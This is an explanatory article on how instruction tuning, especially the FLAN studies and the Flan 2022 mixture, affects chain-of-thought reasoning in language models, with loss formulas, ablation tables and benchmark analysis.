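# Instruction tuning and latent reasoning in language models: what the FLAN studies found about chain-of-thought data

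## Base models, instruction tuning and chain of thought

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model, which was built to continue text, to carry out requests. Developers train the model further on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction and paired with a target response. Google researchers described the method under this name in 2021 and called their tuned model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. In 2022, a larger Google collection added a small share of examples whose responses spell out intermediate reasoning steps before the answer. Models tuned with those examples could reason step by step on request, while similar models tuned without them did so poorly. The examples may have taught the models a new skill or led them to use one they had already learned in pretraining.

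### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really do come next in a huge body of text receive high probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

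The model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text so far before producing the next. A base model has had this training but has not been tuned to follow instructions.

That objective does not reward answering questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions, as on a worksheet. A base model given one arithmetic problem can therefore produce another, which its training treats as a good continuation. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said it might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing how such a text would continue on a random web page. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google had the same problem with LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter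 base model behind FLAN. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they judged it unsuited to natural instructions and tested the untuned model with GPT-3's prompts instead.

Instruction tuning keeps the prediction of tokens and changes the texts. Each example has a prompt P, which holds the instruction and any input, and a target response R. The loss, as *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) defines it, is the negative log-likelihood of the response given the instruction. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write it out for a dataset of N pairs:

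$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log p(r_{ij}\mid P_i, r_{i,<j})$$

Here r with indices i and j is the j-th token of the i-th response, "<j" marks the earlier tokens in that response, and M is the number of response tokens in the whole dataset. The instruction tokens affect the prediction but are not counted in the loss. If the target is the single token "15" and the model gives it a probability of 0.15, its loss is −ln 0.15, or about 1.90. At a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11.

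This is the usual form, but it may not be the best. Chatterjee and colleagues trained five models on three datasets, varying the loss weights on prompt and response tokens, and found an average relative gain of about 6.5% over the standard loss. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because in each case it uses whichever of 35 weightings had the best test score.

The denominator has a side effect that bears on reasoning data. Because the sum runs over tokens, long responses weigh more than short ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 examples have a worked solution of 60 tokens and the other 90 have an answer of three tokens. The worked solutions then supply 600 of the 870 target tokens, or 69% of the terms in the loss, from a tenth of the examples. So a small share of reasoning data, counted in examples, can still have a large pull on the parameters. (Code that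 first averages within each example would remove this tilt.)

The training mixture is the set of data sources in a tuning run and the share each one receives. To learn what one source contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they train again without that source and measure what changes. They prefer to measure on held-out tasks, which are test tasks kept out of the tuning data. Studies differ in how much they hold out. Some exclude only the test dataset itself. The FLAN paper by Wei and colleagues was stricter and excluded every dataset of the same type, so a model tested on textual entailment had seen no entailment tasks during tuning.

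### One problem in four forms

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer, and a direct answer omits that reasoning. Either can follow a zero-shot prompt, which contains only an instruction, or a few-shot prompt, which also contains a few solved examples. The table shows one invented problem as a training example in all four combinations, with a single solved example in the few-shot rows.

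| Form | Prompt (adds no loss) | Target (every token adds loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, zero-shot | Give only the final number. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 15 |
| Direct, few-shot | Give only the final number. A shelf holds 3 rows of 5 jars, and 2 jars break. How many jars are left? 13. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 15 |
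| Chain of thought, zero-shot | Work through the problem, then answer. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. Selling 9 leaves 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. |
| Chain of thought, few-shot | Work through the problem, then answer. A shelf holds 3 rows of 5 jars, and 2 jars break. How many jars are left? Three rows of 5 jars make 15 jars. Losing 2 leaves 15 − 2 = 13. The answer is 13. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. Selling 9 leaves 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. |

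Examples are reasoning data if their target contains a chain of thought followed by the answer, as in the last two rows. In the few-shot row, the solution about the jars is part of the prompt, so the loss doesn't include it and it serves only as a pattern for the model to follow.

A test prompt can ask for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, and it need not match the format used in training. A model tuned only on direct answers can be tested with a prompt that asks for steps. The main FLAN findings concern how models perform in this case.

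### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts, with no change to the models' parameters. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues replaced the bare answers in the solved examples of few-shot prompts with short written solutions, and reported the results in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The most striking result came from PaLM 540B, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems. In the April 2022 version of the paper, accuracy rose from 17.9% with direct examples to 58.1% with chains of thought. The final version lists 56.9% for the model by itself and 58.6% when a small program redoes the arithmetic in the model's equations. Citations of the paper use both 58.1% and 56.9%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

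Later in 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce much of the improvement that worked examples give. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt gives the problem and ends with the phrase, and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model supplies the number. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for a prompt with eight worked examples. However, OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions. PaLM 540B had not been trained that way, and it rose from 12.5% to 43.0%, so it is better evidence about base models.

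Writing out intermediate steps helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To answer the baker's problem directly, it must get from the question to "15" within the computation for that one token. With a chain of thought, it first produces "24", which becomes part of the text it uses to predict later tokens. This lets the model work through a long problem in shorter steps, each using the results of earlier ones.

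Wei and colleagues ran two controls on LaMDA 137B that support this account. The first replaced the reasoning with a string of dots to test whether extra computation was enough. Accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4%, against 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% for chains of thought. The second tested whether worked solutions help merely by activating relevant knowledge. It put the reasoning after the answer, where the model could not use it to produce the answer, and accuracy was 6.1%. The difference was larger on a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a name, where accuracy was 77.5% with the reasoning before the answer and 0.0% with the reasoning after it.

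The content of the steps matters as well as their position. An equation alone, without sentences, gave 5.4% accuracy on GSM8K, though it did help on easier word problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate directly into an equation, so the model needs words to break them down.

This did not hold for small models in 2022. On GSM8K, chains of thought lowered the accuracy of PaLM 8B from 4.9% to 4.1% and that of the smallest LaMDA, with 420 million parameters, from 2.6% to 0.4%. Chains of thought raised the accuracy of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 9.6% to 29.9%. Small models sometimes failed because their text became repetitive or never reached an answer that a scoring program could read.

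A model's answer does not always depend on the chain of thought it writes. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how a model's answer changes during reasoning by forcing it to answer after each step. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the forced answer always matched the one the model gave without reasoning. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for intermediate results, so the figure should not carry over to problems like the baker's. Still, it is a reason not to treat the presence of a chain as proof that the answer depended on it.

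### How often a model reasons, and how well

A latent ability is one that the base model has but seldom shows under ordinary prompting. Eliciting makes a model use an ability it already has; teaching gives it one it lacked. The two can produce the same improvement on a test, so a score alone cannot tell them apart. A simple decomposition helps. Let f be the share of a model's answers that contain a chain of thought, c its accuracy when it writes one, and d its accuracy when it does not. Its overall accuracy A is then

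$$A = f\cdot c + (1-f)\cdot d.$$

In an invented example, a model is right 50% of the time when it writes a chain of thought and 15% of the time when it answers directly. Before tuning, it writes a chain on 10% of questions, so its overall accuracy is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 18.5%. After tuning, it writes a chain on 95% of questions and its accuracy rises to about 48%, although it reasons no better. A second model writes chains on 95% of questions both before and after tuning, and its direct answers are also right 15% of the time. Tuning raises its accuracy with a chain from 20% to 50%, so its overall accuracy rises from about 20% to about 48%. The two models' scores look nearly alike in a results table, but tuning elicited reasoning that the first model could already do, whereas it improved the second model's reasoning.

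In practice, tuning can change both f and c. A rise in c does not prove that tuning improved the model's reasoning, because c also rises if the model only learns to end its chains with a readable answer. The formula also implies that reasoning more often (a higher f) lowers the score when c is below d. For PaLM 8B on GSM8K, c was slightly below d, so any increase in f would have lowered the score.

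OpenAI trained GPT-3 into InstructGPT using human demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human ratings. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post on this work, made an early argument that such training elicits existing abilities. It suggests that the process "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. FLAN's tuning likewise took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining. It is implausible that so little training taught the models arithmetic or English from scratch. But a narrow procedure may need far less training, and the ratio doesn't show whether writing out steps was such a procedure.

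Using the formula as a test requires measuring c with forced chains, which means making the model write one on every question. Otherwise, c reflects only the questions on which the model happens to write a chain. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and that with chains the model gets 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, so the true c is 50%. If the model writes chains only on the easy half, scoring those answers gives a c of 80%. If it writes them only on the hard half, the result is 20%, and an observer may conclude that reasoning is useless. For the same reason, d should come from forced direct answers.

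In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 models with downloadable weights for only the final answer. On GSM8K, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Long answers were more common on harder questions, with difficulty measured by how often other models' direct answers were wrong. Each 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. A careless estimate of c would therefore be too low for these models, although nobody has shown that the models of 2022 behaved the same way.

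Ariel and colleagues also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting it off 16 tokens later. These forced answers provide a check on the formula. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long answers that models gave against instructions were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced direct answers were right 17.7% of the time and prompted chains of thought 46.9%, so the unrequested reasoning recovered most of the benefit. Stronger support for the formula comes from an experiment that involved no training and changed only the sentence asking for the final answer. The new wordings changed how often models wrote at length (f). In all 13 models whose f on GSM8K shifted by at least 0.2, accuracy (A) rose with f, while accuracy on forced direct answers stayed flat.

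The formula also predicts the apparent benefit of chains when the "direct" score they are compared with already includes some reasoning. This benefit is c − A, or (1 − f)(c − d). For the commercial model Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, chains added 16.0 points on MATH-500 over forced direct answers, and 79% of its supposedly direct answers were long. The formula therefore predicts an apparent benefit of 3.4 points, and Ariel and colleagues measured 2.7. The fit is looser elsewhere, partly because length is a crude sign of reasoning. On GSM8K, only 63% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. The correction did not work on HotpotQA, where correct answers are often long names.

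Getting models to answer directly has become harder since the FLAN years, when the difficulty was getting them to write steps at all. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six widely used models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed visible reasoning in 99.9% of its open-ended answers even with its thinking mode disabled. For the five models whose thinking mode could be switched off fully, strict instructions to give only the answer raised compliance on open-ended questions from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Unlike the models in the FLAN studies, models like these start with f, the frequency of visible reasoning, close to its maximum, so tuning can do little to raise it.

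### The FLAN family and its benchmarks

Researchers now use "Flan" for the tuning data as much as for the models. The main dates are these:

- September 2021: Google tunes LaMDA-PT on 62 datasets phrased as instructions. Later papers call this collection Flan 2021. It contains no reasoning data.
- October 2022: Chung and colleagues at Google introduce Flan 2022, with over 1,800 tasks and some reasoning data, and use it to make Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The largest of these models is a tuned PaLM 540B.
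- 2023: Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, release the Flan 2022 data and templates to the public and measure the contribution of each ingredient.
- 2024: The Allen Institute for AI puts 17.0 billion tokens of Flan data into the training of its open model OLMo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The data enters during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and tuning that uses a smaller, higher-quality mixture.
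- December 2025: Flan data makes up 5.0% of the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture in *Olmo 3* (2025), beside other instruction data and synthetic reasoning data.

Olmo 3 Base is called a base model, although its training included instructions and worked reasoning. FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, which had only language-model pretraining, so an experiment on a recent base model has a different starting point from FLAN's.

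Three benchmarks recur throughout this research:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests exam knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) collects 23 tasks, many of them calling for several steps of deduction, on which PaLM scored below human raters.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems and comes with a training set of human-written solutions, which tuning mixtures can include, so it is not always a held-out task.

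## The first FLAN experiments, without reasoning data

Wei, Bosma and colleagues made FLAN's training data from 62 existing datasets, which they sorted into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn its entries into instructions. Up to three templates reverse the task, so a set of film reviews also yields instructions to write a review. Prompts for classification tasks end with a list of the permitted answers. Even the mathematics questions come without worked solutions.

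Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 250 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in the pretraining data. The researchers held out a whole cluster for each test, which required tuning a separate model each time, so "FLAN" is a set of models. They also removed clusters that were too similar to the one under test. For example, the model tested on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, was not tuned on paraphrase data either.

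Zero-shot FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was also zero-shot, and on 10 when GPT-3 was few-shot. These counts use the template that did best on separate development data. GPT-3 was pretrained differently, however, so comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative about tuning. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) reports that FLAN improved on zero-shot prompting in all but four of the 25 tasks.

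### What a few examples could already bring out

The FLAN paper also lists few-shot scores for the base model, LaMDA-PT. These scores help to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it, because solved examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

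| Held-out test | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 (inference) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

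In the first four rows, five or ten examples brought the base model to about FLAN's level. It could already translate from French and answer the trivia questions, but it needed examples to show it what to do. After tuning, it needed only an instruction, even though the model tested on translation had seen no translation tasks during tuning. This is good evidence that tuning elicited abilities the model already had.

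The results look different for natural language inference, where examples in the prompt did not help the base model but tuning on other kinds of task did. Tuning may have taught the model something new, or a handful of examples may be a poor way to bring out an ability it already had.

Another experiment used prompt tuning, which learns a short series of vectors to place before the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. If instruction tuning only makes existing abilities easier to reach, a well-trained prompt should give the base model much of the same benefit. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, FLAN led the base model by 22 points with 32 training examples but by only 3.5 with the full training set, which fits this explanation. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the lead instead grew from about 6 points to 19. That result fits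 the explanation poorly, though it does not prove that instruction tuning taught the model a new ability, because a learned prompt can change a model's behavior only to a limited extent.

### Removing the instructions

Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning without instructions to check whether training on many tasks was enough to explain FLAN's improvement. In one version, the model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In another, each input began with the names of the task and dataset. The scores below are averages over four held-out clusters.

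| Prompt in tuning | Prompt in testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural instructions | Natural instructions | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Natural instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Natural instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |

The second row somewhat overstates the value of instructions, because that model was tested with them but not trained on them. The last row avoids this problem because its model was both trained and tested with names, and it still scored 8.2 points below FLAN. So multitask training alone does not explain the gain. On inference tasks, however, the model in the last row scored 60.2 to FLAN's 56.2, largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples.

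Instruction tuning may not teach models to read instructions closely. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter T5, an openly available Google model, on a large collection of tasks with written definitions. They then reduced the definitions to a list of possible labels for classification tasks and removed them entirely for other tasks. The results were almost as good as with the full definitions.

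They also compared tuning with picking a valid label at random, which gives 42.6% accuracy on the classification tasks. With one training example per task, tuning raised the share of answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from about 13% to 43%. After one example per task, the model had therefore learned little beyond the form of an answer, though accuracy reached 52% with 200 examples per task.

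The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Kung and Peng's experiment on definitions, the prompts still contained two solved examples, from which a model could work out the task. FLAN's test prompts had none, so the model depended on the instruction to identify the task. Both results fit the view that an instruction helps mainly by specifying the task and the kind of answer to give. However, Kung and Peng tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and larger models may make more use of the instruction's wording.

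### Tasks already phrased as text to complete

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks testing commonsense reasoning or coreference, which means identifying what a pronoun or phrase refers to. These tasks were already phrased as unfinished sentences or paragraphs, which pretraining prepares a model to continue. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning is not useful where instructions are largely redundant.

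Several of the differences were small. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. On Winogrande, a coreference test, it fell from 68.3% to 67.3%. FLAN did much worse on ReCoRD, where the model fills in the missing name in a statement about a news story. It averaged 67.8%, while the base model reached 87.6% with one example in its prompt.

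This pattern suggests that tuning elicited abilities the base model already had, at least on these tasks. HellaSwag scores had plenty of room to rise if tuning had improved the model's commonsense judgement, but tuning helped least where the base model already understood the format. StoryCloze, in which the model also has to choose the right ending to a story, is a counterexample. The base model scored 79.5% and FLAN scored 92.2%, so tuning sometimes helped even when the base model already understood the format.

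The result could also mean that tuning taught the model to follow instructions, which text completion does not require. The seven tasks can't distinguish between teaching that skill and eliciting it from a model that already had it.

Similar work by another group shows that an instruction can even hide an ability. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes T0, an 11-billion-parameter T5 tuned on prompts from 36 contributors. T0's median score on HellaSwag was 33.65% with instructions but 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's, without them. But dropping the instructions made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

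### Why small models got worse

Wei and colleagues also tuned base models of five sizes on about 40 tasks. Tuning improved results on held-out tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened results for the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggested that learning the tuning tasks may use up a small model's entire capacity, leaving it less able to handle new ones, while a large model has room left over and also learns to follow instructions. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't measure capacity. The experiment also used a single choice of held-out clusters and no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so it could not locate the size at which tuning starts to help.

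The result nevertheless became a rule of thumb. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed 68 billion parameters as the scale at which models can learn to follow instructions through tuning, though they noted that smaller T5 models could do it too. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) still repeated that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer do not gain from instruction tuning.

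Other experiments had contradicted it by then. Sanh and colleagues found gains on held-out tasks in T5 models of 3 and 11 billion parameters. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, tuned the BLOOM family of multilingual models and found gains even at 560 million parameters. The gains grew with model size, but neither study found a size below which tuning did harm.

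### From 40 tasks to 1,873

If about 40 tasks use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, hundreds more should exceed the capacity of a smaller one. A 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues bears on this prediction. They tuned T5 models of five sizes, from Small (77 million parameters) to XXL (11 billion), on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on all 1,873. Every selection included the same question-answering and inference tasks, so they could check whether adding other tasks made the models worse at these.

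As Longpre and colleagues added tasks to the tuning data, accuracy on the tasks present in every run peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, with larger models peaking later and losing less. But accuracy on MMLU, which they kept out of the tuning data, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only T5-Small's MMLU accuracy peaked before the full set of tasks, so even T5-Base, with about 220 million parameters, may not have exhausted its capacity.

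The finished models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) lists 35.9% for Flan-T5 Base and 45.1% for Flan-T5 Large, which has 750 million parameters. By comparison, Wei, Tay and colleagues report that untuned models from three families did no better than guessing when they had about 10 billion parameters or fewer.

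More tasks had helped in the 2021 study too. FLAN's held-out results improved as Wei and colleagues went from one tuning cluster to seven, although sentiment analysis added little. Moving from one dataset per cluster to four raised the average by almost 10%, while extra templates for the same datasets made almost no difference. The conflict is therefore about small models, and the two experiments differ in many ways that could explain it:

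| | FLAN size experiment, 2021 | T5 task-scaling experiment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decoder-only: one network handles prompt and response | Encoder-decoder: separate parts read the prompt and write the response |
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token | Filling in missing spans of text, then a shorter period of ordinary language modelling |
| Sizes | 422 million to 137 billion | 77 million to 11 billion |
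| Tuning tasks | About 40 | 8 to 1,873 |
| Tuning prompts | Instructions without solved examples | Prompts with and without solved examples, and some reasoning data |
| Held-out test | Inference, closed-book questions and commonsense, with the whole clusters removed | MMLU, with other science exam questions in every run |
| Comparison | The same model before tuning | The same model tuned on fewer tasks |

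The last two rows show why the 2023 experiment can prove only so much. School science questions are similar to parts of MMLU, so the experiment's held-out test was less strict than FLAN's. The experiment also compared tuned models only with one another. The improvement in performance from 8 tasks to 1,873 is evidence against the idea that tasks use up a small model's capacity, but it does not show that tuning on 40 tasks would have beaten no tuning.

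The most obvious possible explanations for the disagreement with FLAN were architecture and pretraining. Sanh and colleagues proposed the difference in pretraining as one reason, and the greater variety of their prompts as another. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, tested the pretraining explanation by training models with different architectures and pretraining objectives on the same text, then tuning them on the same tasks. The encoder-decoder that had learned to fill in missing text did best after tuning, scoring 60.6% on the tests used for T0. Tuning raised the score of a decoder-only model pretrained on next-token prediction, like FLAN's, from 42.4% to 51.4%.

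That decoder-only model had 4.8 billion parameters, well within the range where FLAN's tuning did harm. Its starting score was barely above chance (41.7%), and unsuitable prompts may have been the reason. But it also improved on a wider set of tests that used GPT-3-style prompts, from 44.2% to 50.4%, where chance was about 33%. Architecture and pretraining therefore affect how much a model gains, but they do not explain why FLAN's small models got worse.

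Another possible explanation is the amount of tuning. Wang and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues both tuned on 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as FLAN used. In the BLOOM experiments, scores on language-understanding tasks kept rising as tuning went on, so small decoder-only models may just need more tuning. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports a negative result consistent with this, in which GPT-2 models of under 1.5 billion parameters stayed near chance on MMLU and BBH after tuning on only 52,000 examples. None of these studies varied both the amount of tuning and the size of the model while keeping the rest of FLAN's setup fixed, so the cause remains unclear.

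### The pull towards short answers

Most targets in these early mixtures were short, which affected the length of the models' outputs as well as their accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their tuned models' scores on translation and summarization rose at first and then fell as tuning continued. On programming problems, the tuned model's solutions had 70% fewer characters than the base model's. The researchers traced this to the short texts in the tuning data. When they made a model generate a minimum length of text, its score on a translation task rose by 9 BLEU points, so part of the drop in scores came from stopping too soon.

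The same habit could suppress a chain of thought. In the earlier formula, tuning on direct answers could lower f, the share of responses that contain reasoning, without lowering c, the accuracy of that reasoning. The 2021 FLAN experiments did not test this, because they scored final answers and did not prompt the model for reasoning steps.

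## Removing the reasoning data from the Flan 2022 mixture

Flan 2022 added reasoning data as a separate source, so researchers can train the same model with and without it. Longpre and colleagues made this comparison twice with the 3-billion-parameter T5, once using the weighted mixture behind the Flan-T5 models and once using a version that weights every source equally. Both times, removing the reasoning data made the model much worse at step-by-step problems like those in the mixture. The effect on other tasks is harder to establish.

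### What the mixture contains

Flan 2022 has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Most of them come from three existing collections: Flan 2021, the P3 prompts behind T0, and Super-Natural Instructions, which has about 1,600 tasks. Google added examples of dialogue, program synthesis (writing code from a description) and reasoning. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) count nine reasoning datasets and 1,827 tasks with direct answers. GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematics problems. The other seven (QASC, QED, StrategyQA, SenseMaking, CREAK, ECQA and e-SNLI) pair questions about science, general knowledge, common sense or textual inference with short explanations.

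How often a model trains on each source depends on the source's weight. Longpre and colleagues give a combined 46% to Flan 2021 and the dialogue and program synthesis data, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-Natural Instructions. These add up to 99%, and the reasoning data is the only source left, so its share was probably about 1%, though rounding alone would allow up to 2.5%.

Reasoning data makes up only 1% of the examples in the mixture, but its share of the source data by file size is even smaller. In OpenOrca's *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!*, a public build of all the sources, the reasoning files take up 169 MB of 296 GB, or about 0.06%. Reasoning examples also have longer targets, so their share of the target tokens is larger than 1%. With the invented lengths used earlier, 60 tokens for a worked solution and three for a direct answer, they would supply about 17% of the target tokens.

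The mixture combines zero-shot prompts with few-shot prompts that contain two, three or five solved examples. The templates also vary in where the instruction appears, how the examples are separated and whether multiple-choice questions list their options. Training on each kind of prompt improved a small model's results on both kinds, although Longpre and colleagues had expected the model to get better at one at the expense of the other. Adding 5% few-shot prompts was enough to improve zero-shot results, and adding 10% zero-shot prompts improved few-shot results. The best scores came from mixtures with 10% to 90% few-shot prompts.

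The mixture also uses input inversion, which reverses a task, as some Flan 2021 templates already did. P3 and Super-Natural Instructions also contained some inverted tasks, so Longpre and colleagues inverted the remaining sources, adding three inverted examples for every ten regular ones. A reasoning example has a question, an explanation and an answer, and they used every arrangement in which the model has to write at least one of these. With the baker's problem from earlier, the model might receive the question and the answer "15" and have to write the steps, or receive the steps and have to write the question.

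### Results with the weighted mixture

Longpre and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time and tuned the model again. They tested each version on four groups of tasks:

- Trained tasks: eight question-answering and inference datasets that are part of the mixture.
- The reasoning suite: GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv, which contain arithmetic word problems, plus StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) and CommonsenseQA. The prompts ask for step-by-step explanations.
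- MMLU, which they kept out of training by removing its tasks from Super-Natural Instructions.
- BBH, also held out, with prompts for direct answers and with prompts for chains of thought.

The table gives average scores in percent. The last column is the same T5 tuned on Flan 2021 alone.

| Test | Full Flan 2022 | Without reasoning data | Without input inversion | Without balanced weights | Without few-shot templates | Flan 2021 only |
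|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks, zero-shot | 73.8 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 68.4 |
| Trained tasks, few-shot | 74.8 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning suite, zero-shot | 35.8 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 24.6 |
| Reasoning suite, few-shot | 34.1 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 28.6 | 22.7 |
| MMLU, zero-shot | 50.3 | 47.5 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 41.4 |
| MMLU, few-shot | 52.4 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 34.8 |
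| BBH direct, zero-shot | 26.2 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| BBH direct, few-shot | 39.3 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| BBH with chains, zero-shot | 33.9 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 18.6 | 26.0 |
| BBH with chains, few-shot | 35.2 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 26.9 |

Removing the reasoning data lowered all ten scores. The few-shot score on BBH with chains fell the furthest, from 35.2% to 12.0%. Removing input inversion lowered that score almost as far, to 13.0%, and removing the balanced weights lowered it to 15.4%, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that a model needs reasoning data to reason on new tasks. Removing either input inversion or the balanced weights also lowered the zero-shot scores more than removing the reasoning data did.

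The ablations are not fully independent. Removing input inversion also removes the inverted reasoning examples, removing the few-shot templates removes the prompts that contain worked solutions, and changing the weights may change the share of reasoning data. Some of the drops in the other columns could therefore come from changes to the reasoning data. Even so, the table isn't enough to establish that the drop on BBH is specific to the reasoning data.

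### Scores below guessing

Flan 2021 also contains no reasoning data, yet the model tuned on it scored 26.9% on BBH with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, more than twice the 12.0% scored by the model tuned on Flan 2022 without reasoning data. A lack of reasoning data therefore can't by itself explain the lower score.

The likely explanation is that many of the responses contained nothing a scoring program could read as an answer. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), 8 of the 23 BBH tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five options. Guessing on those 13 tasks, and getting everything else wrong, would still give an average of at least

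$$\frac{8 \times 50\% + 5 \times 20\%}{23} \approx 21.7\%.$$

A model that reasons badly but always names an option should score at least this much. The model trained without reasoning data scored 18.2% and 12.0% with chains of thought.

Results for individual tasks show the same problem in the untuned model. In Hyperbaton, one of the BBH tasks, the model must choose which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2024), the untuned 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 52.0% on this task with direct answers, about chance, and 0.0% with chains of thought. Poor reasoning alone can't explain getting every two-way choice wrong, unless the model has learned the rule backwards.

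The same source helps to estimate what a model would score if it gave readable answers but couldn't do these tasks. Untuned T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters all scored between 27.0% and 29.5% on BBH with direct answers. Size made little difference, which suggests that the models were mostly guessing. Flan 2021's scores with chains of thought, 26.0% and 26.9%, are about the same. They suggest only that a model tuned without reasoning data usually produced an answer in a usable form, not that it could reason through BBH.

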